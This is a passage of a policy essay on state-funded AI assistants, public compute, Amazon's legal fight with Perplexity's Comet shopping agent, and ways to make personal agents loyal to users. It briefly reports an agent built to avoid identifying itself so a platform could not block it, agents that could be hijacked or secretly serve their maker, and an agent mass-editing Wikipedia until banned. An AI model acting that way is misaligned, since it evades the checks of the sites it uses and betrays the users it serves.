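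The course probably helps people use the assistant, but it excludes some of the people who need an assistant most. People with poor eyesight, little free time or little confidence with computers are less likely to finish it. Course certificates also can't show whether people use their subscriptions, or for what.

haqqin.az's *Malta First in the World to Make ChatGPT Plus Free for All Citizens* puts the budget at €7 million. At the ordinary price of $20 a month, that would pay for about 34,000 subscriptions, or 6% of residents. OpenAI may be charging much less, and the budget may have to cover the course too. The public can't check, because the government has refused to publish the agreement, calling it commercially sensitive. It has offered to show the document to an opposition member of parliament in confidence.

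The announced subscription lasts one year, so unless the government extends it, the first users will have to pay or return to the free version from about May 2027. By then some will have built their work or studies around the paid version. OpenAI would gain customers whom the state had trained and introduced to its product, so it has a reason to offer a low price at first. Malta would have less bargaining power over a renewal if thousands of voters expected the service to continue.

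A Maltese user has the advantage of a leading commercial assistant while her ChatGPT subscription lasts. The Korean service depends largely on models that its own backers expect to lag behind the leading ones, but it should connect users to government systems, which a ChatGPT subscription doesn't do. An agent that can prove a user's identity and submit a form can finish a job that ChatGPT might only explain.

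### Shorter subscriptions in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia have smaller schemes that also require training. Singapore's three-year programme, announced in September 2026, covers more than 200 courses. Citizens who complete one can choose from five products, including ChatGPT Plus and the agent Manus, according to Zaobao's *Citizens Who Take Selected AI Courses Can Get Six Months of Free Tools*. Malaysia offered 100,000 subscriptions to young adults in 2026 and plans another 100,000 for 2027, as *Budget 2027* reports.

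| Country | Who qualifies | Condition | What they get | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | All residents | None | Chatbot built mainly on Korean models, with agents planned | To the end of 2030 |
| Malta | Residents aged 14 and over, and citizens abroad | Two-hour course | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal | One year |
| Singapore | Citizens aged 18 and over | A selected AI course | One of five products | Six months, once only |
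| Malaysia | 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 each year | Online courses | Selected AI tools | Three months |

Singapore's choice of products gives users some protection against a poor supplier. But a subscription of three or six months only helps people learn to use an assistant. A tenant whose deposit dispute began in the seventh month would have to face her landlord without one or pay for it herself. Of the four schemes, only South Korea's is both unconditional and long enough for people to plan around. Its value will depend on how much the state and the companies spend each year.

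### Public compute for researchers and firms

Governments were sharing computing power before they offered people AI assistants. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as initiatives that pool publicly funded capacity for broad access. EuroHPC's AI Factories offer computing time and support to researchers and companies, and California plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

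These programmes allocate compute to projects. A university team can apply to train a medical model, but the tenant can't use a research supercomputer to read her lease. But successful applicants get more control than any user of the national assistants, because they can train a new model, alter it and examine how it works.

Research compute can also help people who never use it directly. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce openly licensed language models. Anyone with enough hardware can keep running such a model after the grant ends. South Korea is combining the two approaches. SK Telecom built A.X K2 under a separate state programme for Korean models and will now serve it to the public.

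The promotion agency said the Korean government had bought the equivalent of about 19,000 B200 chips in 2026, mostly to support the country's AI industry. The 512 chips for the public assistant equal 2.7% of that. Much of the rest may benefit the public through better models and new companies, but ordinary citizens have no claim on it.

Garrido-Merchán's standard for a well-run shared resource comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that lasting arrangements tend to let most of the people affected help change the rules, and give them a quick, cheap way to settle conflicts. The national programmes have announced no way for users to vote on what the assistant may refuse, or to contest what it does. Even modest steps towards Ostrom's conditions, such as an elected user panel and an independent complaints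 office, would give people more control than extra tokens would.

### Equal access with unequal returns

None of the four countries has published a trial that compares people who received an assistant with similar people who did not. The most relevant experiment comes from Kenya, where Otis and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2026) randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

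On average, the adviser had no clear effect on business performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, according to a working-paper version of the study.

Suppose a strong business earns $200 a week and a weak one earns $100. With these effects, the strong one would earn $230 and the weak one $92, so giving both owners the same assistant would widen the gap between them from $100 to $138.

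The owners had to decide which of the adviser's suggestions to follow. An owner with experience and savings can reject a bad suggestion or absorb the loss, while a struggling owner who cuts her prices on poor advice may not recover the money. This would also fit the negotiation experiment, in which people using the same model got very different results depending on the instructions they wrote.

The result may not carry over to current systems. Newer models make fewer serious errors in negotiations and may also give better business advice. The effect probably also depends on the task. If an agent finds a benefit and fills in the form correctly, its user has little to judge, so a less experienced person could gain as much as anyone, or more if she would otherwise have missed the benefit. South Korea's planned public-service agents may therefore help people more evenly than its general chatbot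 does.

The Korean government could have measured the assistant's effects by opening the service first to a random sample of residents and comparing their incomes, benefits and complaints with everyone else's. Because all three services open to the whole country on the same day, researchers will find it much harder to separate the assistant's effects from other changes. They could still randomise access to the agent functions that arrive in 2027.

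### What people could do with these assistants

All four schemes can meet the consumption test for the people they reach. A free assistant can explain a letter, help with homework or save someone a subscription fee. Whether it also gives people bargaining or defensive capacity depends on what it will do for them against someone else's wishes.

| Function | Status in South Korea | Whom it could be used against |
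|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, translating and drafting | Part of the first version | Anyone, if the user turns a draft into a complaint |
| Issuing certificates and booking trains | Planned in stages | Nobody |
| Finding benefits and applying for them | Planned in stages | The state, but only for money its own rules already grant |
| Shopping and paying | Planned in stages | Sellers, if the agent searches freely among rivals |
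| Appealing against a refused benefit or a tax bill | Not announced | The state |
| Cancelling a contract with the assistant's operator, or filing a complaint | Not announced | SK Telecom, KT or Kakao |

The benefit finder is the planned function most valuable to poor people. Many may not know what they are entitled to, and an agent that applies on their behalf would get them money. But the state sets the rules and can reduce the benefit, so the function gives people little power to bargain over the terms.

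At an exhibition in October, KT's assistant was given a budget of 200,000 won to dress a wedding guest. It chose clothes and shoes for 138,210 won and went straight to a purchase screen. Such an agent gives a shopper bargaining capacity if it can buy from a cheaper rival, but only convenience if it steers her towards KT's partners.

Several of the government's other AI services don't act for the citizen. The cabinet heard plans for 31 public services in 2026 and 15 more in 2027. Besides health and tax advice, they include systems to support civil servants, detect children at risk and predict where missing people may be. These systems may be very useful, but they increase the state's capacity. The ministry also plans to add public services to AI for All in stages, which may make it hard for a citizen to tell whether she is talking to her own representative or to the office she is dealing with.

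A Maltese user who wants to challenge a government decision may be better placed in this respect, because she can ask ChatGPT to draft the appeal and the Maltese government doesn't run the model. She would still have to file the appeal herself, and she could lose access to the assistant before the case ended. Her subscription gives her less of an advantage over a landlord, who can buy the same one for $20 a month.

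None of the four schemes was designed mainly to defend its users. A Korean agent that is available by phone and can follow a conversation could warn an older user about a caller posing as a prosecutor. Even a modest model can do this well. But an agent that can prove its user's identity and make payments is also an attractive target for hijackers. Adding scam warnings and strict payment limits would protect South Koreans more than raising the chatbot's score from 90% to 95% of a foreign rival's.

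Researchers could test the Korean assistants' independence soon after launch. They could collect benefit refusals that tribunals later overturned, give each assistant the original refusal letter, and count how often it recommends an appeal and drafts a competent one. They could then repeat the test with complaints against SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. An assistant that politely explains every refusal but rarely mentions appeals would be of little use to people who were wrongly refused, even if it served the state well as an information service.

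## Personal agents facing platforms, institutions and their own providers

Even an agent that can draft a good appeal can work only if others allow it. Its provider can change it or switch it off, and the websites where its user has accounts can refuse to deal with it. A guaranteed agent has both problems, however much compute it comes with.

### Dependence on a generous supplier

The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him come and go as he pleases. Nobody interferes with the slave, but Pettit holds that he is still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's permission and he has to keep the master happy.

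Suppose a company gives every citizen an excellent agent and never cuts, alters or monitors it, though it is free to do so at any time. A tenant may still hesitate to use her agent to complain about the company, or about a landlord who is one of the company's big customers. A larger compute allotment would not help, because she would have more to lose.

Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference can reply that a power barely reduces a person's freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it. A company that wants to keep its customers has good reasons not to use such a power. This reply seems right for a music service, but it is less convincing for an agent in the middle of a dispute, where one interruption before a deadline can lose the case.

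Another reply is that Pettit's argument is sound, but people don't have to remain dependent. A court could enforce the tenant's legal right to the agent, she could switch to a competing supplier, or she could own the hardware and a copy of the model. Pettit objects only to interference that the people affected cannot control. A rule that let a provider suspend hijacked agents could therefore be compatible with his view if it required the provider to give reasons and included a right of appeal.

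The argument also matters more as people depend on agents for more. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) observe that most people don't experience the rules of online platforms as a serious loss of freedom, because the rules are easy to follow and rarely carry heavy penalties. They expect this to change if people come to do everything online through agents.

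### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of a user's freedom to send an agent to a website concerns shopping on Amazon. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Its optional Assistant can find and buy things on request. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the Assistant sends screenshots of what the browser shows to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, and only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

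Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to send identifying text that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

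The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*).

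An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported her. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly gave that party their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On that reasoning, a customer's permission does not authorize access once the platform objects.

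The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order the following week and overturned it on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out the court's reasoning:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word refers to people and companies.
2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one doing the accessing.
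3. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so Perplexity was not doing it either.
4. The person accessing Amazon was therefore the user, with the Assistant's help.

The court added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. It also held that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the outcome right both legally and technically.

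Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a November hearing the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable. In the latest ruling, issued by 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

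### What the case settles for users

The August decision makes it harder for a platform to use hacking law against a company that supplies agents, at least when the agent works through the user's own browser. It does not give anyone a right to send an agent. The court decided only what Amazon was likely to prove on the facts so far, and said that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

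The decision may also move some of the legal risk from the company to its customers. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might have a claim against her. Eric Goldman, an internet law teacher who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, raises this possibility. He warns that people could face serious liability if they had to check their permission to visit every site. A shop would rarely need to sue a shopper, though, because it can close her account.

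Where a guaranteed agent's browser runs could matter a lot in court. A model in a data centre can work through a browser on the user's computer, as Comet does. But a service for people who have only a basic phone would have to visit websites from the operator's own servers, and under the court's reasoning the operator might be the one accessing them. People with the least equipment could end up with the agents that platforms can most easily challenge in court.

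Comet also reduces the user's privacy, because it works through her browser by sending Perplexity screenshots of her account. The design that helped Perplexity in court therefore depends on her trusting the company with what she sees.

### A block without a lawsuit

Amazon could also block agents itself, which was quicker than suing. On 20 September, ten days after losing in the appeals court, it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. Users who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

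Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works if an agent's maker runs a business between customer and shop, with its own fees and favoured sellers. But an agent that only carries out the customer's wishes is more like a friend who phones the restaurant for her. Neither Muse's users nor Amazon can easily tell which description fits.

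Meta and Amazon, two of the largest platforms, were on opposite sides of this dispute. The shopper had a contract with each but no say in whether Meta refused Amazon's request or Amazon blocked her agent.

### Agents that serve users and agents that serve platforms

Kapoor and colleagues predicted in 2025 that platforms would restrict independent agents however they could. To explain why, they classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side, as a lawyer does, or deal with both, as a matchmaker does, by whose interests they advance, and by how much they control what the two sides can do. They argue that today's big platforms deal with both sides, serve their own interests and largely control what users can do with each other. They cite eBay, which detects and forbids attempts to share contact details through its site.

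They call an agent built on this model a platform agent, and expect it to make four existing problems worse:

- **Surveillance.** Advertising now relies on statistical guesses about millions of people. An agent that had handled someone's affairs for years would know her like a close friend, and a company could use that knowledge to influence her.
- **Steering.** Guests can sometimes avoid Airbnb's fee by arranging a second stay directly with the owner. Someone who leaves all her bookings to Airbnb's agent would have less chance to do so.
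- **Attention.** An agent that summarises the news chooses both what its user reads and how it is worded.
- **Rules.** A company can build its policies into the agent, which then refuses an action before the user has taken it.

The proposed alternative, an agent advocate, works only for its user and runs on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could protect her from tracking, compare matchmaking services, and negotiate directly with the other side's representative. It could also do some of the work of coordinating with other users, which people now rarely attempt.

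This is an argument about incentives more than a report of what agents do, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Platform agents may be more convenient, and people may prefer them. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. A company that starts by serving users may later find it more profitable to serve advertisers. Researchers also don't yet know how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, so a user's own agent, running on her own machine, could still work against her.

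The dispute between Amazon and Meta supports the prediction about blocking, but neither company offers a clear example of an advocate. Meta is one of the platforms that Kapoor and colleagues worry about. If a court forced Amazon to admit Muse, the ruling might only change which platform steers users.

### When may a platform refuse an agent?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes three principles to govern such disputes. Delegation means a person who is allowed to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Transparency means agents identify themselves and platforms disclose which agents they restrict. Proportional restriction means platforms limit agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive method that works.

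The paper argues that platforms should not be able to block a user's agent just because they already stop people from lending their accounts to friends. A friend might otherwise have bought her own subscription, but an agent would not have. The paper treats the agent as a tool like a browser, which websites may not choose for their visitors. This argument applies only while the agent works for the user alone. If the agent also collects training data for its maker, it is doing more than the user delegated, and the paper would let platforms block it.

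The principles give mixed results for Amazon's complaints about Muse, as Constantin reports them:

| Amazon's complaint | Likely result under the three principles |
|---|---|
| Muse does not identify itself | A good reason to restrict it |
| It appears to store customers' passwords | A good reason if true; Meta says Muse cannot see them |
| It scrapes account data | Depends on whether the data is for the user or for Meta |
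| It bypasses Amazon's personalised pages | Probably a poor reason, because it protects Amazon's way of selling |

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which gives its maker a reason to hide it, as Perplexity did. Platforms then have a reason to treat all automated visitors as hostile. A law that requires agents to identify themselves needs to limit blocking too, because otherwise it would make users worse off.

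Agents also impose costs on platforms. According to some platforms cited in the paper, one request to an agent can produce 20 times the traffic of a human visit. The least restrictive response may be a limit on how fast agents can make requests, or a small fee. If a page costs a shop a hundredth of a cent to serve and an agent reads 200 pages, a two-cent fee would cover the shop's cost. If the agent would have saved the user $10, a ban would cost her far more than the fee.

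Advertising is a harder problem. An agent that reads a page for its user may never load the adverts that pay for it. The paper compares agents with ad blockers, which are legal, and suggests that agents could make small payments to publishers instead. Large platforms can probably adapt, but a small news site might close before such payments replace its advertising income.

### Insurers, landlords and public offices

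A ban on agents does more harm when an institution imposes it than when a shopping platform does. A shopper whose agent cannot use Amazon can shop elsewhere, but a patient cannot take a refused claim to a different insurer, and a tenant cannot ask another landlord for her deposit.

The Ninth Circuit's footnote would let an American landlord try Amazon's method by accepting complaints only through his website and forbidding automated use in the site's terms. A tenant could still have her agent write a complaint and then paste it in herself. But the agent's bargaining value came largely from filing and following up with almost no effort, which the ban would prevent. Software companies that store customers' data have recently begun to block agents in much the same way, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*.

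Institutions may also have trouble coping with the volume of material that agents produce. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteer reviewers soon noticed and banned it, but hundreds of such agents could have overwhelmed them. An appeals office may face a similar volume of letters and be legally obliged to answer every one.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 appeals a month and grants 300. Agents then help people write better letters, and the number of appeals rises to 5,000. If the new appeals have as much merit as the old ones and the office hires enough staff, 1,500 people win. If the office instead automates its replies and grants only 5%, 250 people win, fewer than before.

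Companies that sell appeal tools can exaggerate what the tools do. Even if 70% of a tool's users win, the tool may have added little, since people with strong cases may be the ones who pay for help. A success rate also doesn't reflect how many more people appeal, which can be the largest benefit. Suppose 2 in 100 people with a refused claim appeal on their own, 20 in 100 appeal with an agent, and half of the appeals in each group succeed. The success rate is the same, but ten people win instead of one. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of people with refused claims and compare how much money each half recovers, counting those who never appeal.

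### When the provider changes the terms

The agent's own provider can stop it more easily than any website can. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions to power outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs agents continuously. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that users could keep using Claude through those tools if they paid for their usage. Before the change, some ran agents around the clock on a $20-a-month subscription.

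Anthropic's Boris Cherny attributed the change to capacity. He said the company had not built its subscriptions for such heavy use and was prioritizing customers of its own products and its pay-per-use service. This is plausible, given how much compute agents use. The change also suited Anthropic commercially, since it gave the company more control over prices and made outside tools less attractive than its own.

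Cherny announced the change late on a Friday, and users spent the weekend looking for alternatives. OpenClaw's creator, whom OpenAI had hired, said he had urged Anthropic to reconsider. A user whose agent was handling an appeal due on Monday could have paid the new price, if she could afford it, or finished the appeal herself.

Anthropic may have been right to act, but on Pettit's view its users were still dependent, because they had no say in the decision and could not appeal it. A guarantee could deal with real shortages while leaving less to the provider's discretion, for example by requiring a month's notice and the same price per token for outside tools as for the provider's own.

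Withdrawals for safety need different rules. If attackers have found a way to hijack an agent, its provider should stop it at once, because a month's notice would give the attackers more time to exploit the flaw. The provider could still owe the user a safe replacement, such as an older model without access to her accounts. Some restrictions would remain in every case, including OpenAI's limits on public access to advanced cyber functions.

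Providers can also watch what their users do. In November 2026, two Californians brought a proposed class action alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and had not opened the Assistant. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that page addresses can reveal search terms and sensitive interests. The complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for profiles, advertising or training. By 30 November, Perplexity had not filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

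### Running a model at home

An open-weight model running on a user's own computer protects her from all three powers in the domination argument, because its developer cannot switch it off, alter it or see what she asks it.

A model small enough to run at home trails the frontier by up to a year, but having it as a fallback can improve her position even if she rarely uses it. Suppose a commercial agent is worth $60 a month to her and the home model would be worth $40. If the commercial provider cuts her off, she loses $20 of value a month instead of $60, so the provider has correspondingly less power over her.

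She would still depend on developers for new versions. Kapoor and colleagues expect companies such as Meta and Google to use their licences to stop agents from drawing revenue away from their platforms, and note that Chinese models are subject to Chinese government rules. Websites such as Amazon could also still block her agent, even if it ran at home.

### Moving to another agent

Competition protects a user only if she can take her data with her when she switches agents. An agent learns her habits and stores her correspondence, so a new one without that information would serve her badly at first. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to apply existing data portability rules to agents from the start. The ACCESS Act, a US bill from 2025, would more generally protect people's ability to move their data between platforms.

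To switch providers in the middle of her dispute, the tenant would have to transfer the evidence, the deadlines, her instructions and the agent's permission to use her email, so a file of old conversations would not be enough. If her provider raised its price tenfold, she would leave if the transfer took an afternoon, but she might have to pay the higher price until the case ended if it took a month.

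Portability reduces the power of any one provider, but not the power that providers share. If every provider refuses a certain kind of request or pays the same chip owner more, a user gains nothing by switching. She is then in the same position as the visitor in Widerquist's casino parable. Portability also does not reduce the power of the landlord or the websites.

### A duty of loyalty

Human agents already have legal duties of loyalty, care and obedience to the people they act for. Legislators could impose similar duties on companies that supply AI agents. A company that took a commission for steering a user to a more expensive insurer would then be liable to that user, even if its terms of service allowed this.

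In the case against Perplexity, the plaintiffs rely on privacy and wiretapping laws, so the court may have to examine how a setting was described to users and what they consented to. Under a duty of loyalty, the court could also ask whether sending Perplexity the addresses served the users.

A duty of loyalty would legally bar the provider from serving somebody else, but a user can enforce it only if she discovers the breach. A small commission would be at least as hard to spot as the losses in Anthropic's market experiment, so regulators would need to send test customers with identical requests and compare the results. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest credentials certifying that an agent owes its user this duty.

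A provider that owes its users a duty of loyalty may still be free to close its service the day before a user's appeal is heard. A lawyer often needs a court's permission to drop a client in the middle of a lawsuit, and a similar rule could protect people whose agents are handling appeals.

### A right of access for agents

The Amazon case left platforms with the power to block agents, and a right of access would limit that power. Kapoor and colleagues propose that regulators ban platforms from blocking agents on their ordinary web pages, and perhaps require platforms to offer authorised agents a direct connection.

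US law currently offers little support for this. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors, and a platform can describe another company's agent as a competitor. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests a narrower route through consumer law. If a platform advertises full access while secretly slowing or blocking agents, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception. But Amazon told Muse's users openly that it was blocking them, so a deception claim would probably not have helped them.

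A broader right would need legislation. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, whose full title refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer.

Such a right would stop a platform from excluding agents, but the platform could still rank products and set prices. The right would also admit everyone's agents, including those of the most powerful people and companies. Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets before ordinary fans could. If a platform had to accept one agent from every fan and ten thousand from a broker, fans could be worse off than if it banned all agents. A right of access for scarce goods would have to limit how many agents each person or company may send.

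As another safeguard, Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting people instruct their agents to deal only with agents of similar capability. That could work in a market with many sellers, but the tenant could not use it against her landlord, who already has her money and has no reason to downgrade his agent.

### Public provision

A government could run the models behind personal agents itself, or pay for the computing power to run open ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that if good agents still need more computing power than home hardware can provide, affordable compute will matter as much as open models. With public supply, a private company could not raise prices or end the service for commercial reasons.

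Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, describes the change as the difference between being a customer, who has to accept new terms or leave, and being a citizen, who can vote and organise to change a programme. Her model is Norway's oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion, publishes its holdings and follows a mandate set by parliament. She argues no change in terms of service can take away the public's claim on it.

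The fund is a good example of accountable ownership but not of a personal guarantee, because its payouts finance public services. A majority in parliament could also change its rules, and companies can try to influence that majority. Weeks points out that OpenAI's president funds a political group that opposes state AI safety laws.

Public provision gives the state the power that the company gave up, which is a problem for anyone in a dispute with the state. Legal aid offers a partial answer, because the government pays the lawyer but the lawyer owes loyalty to the client and may sue the government. A public agent could work the same way if an independent body ran it, officials had no access to its records, and users could spend their entitlement on another supplier.

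Legislators could still cut the budget, as they can with legal aid, but only openly and for everyone, so they could not switch off the agent of one person who had become a nuisance.
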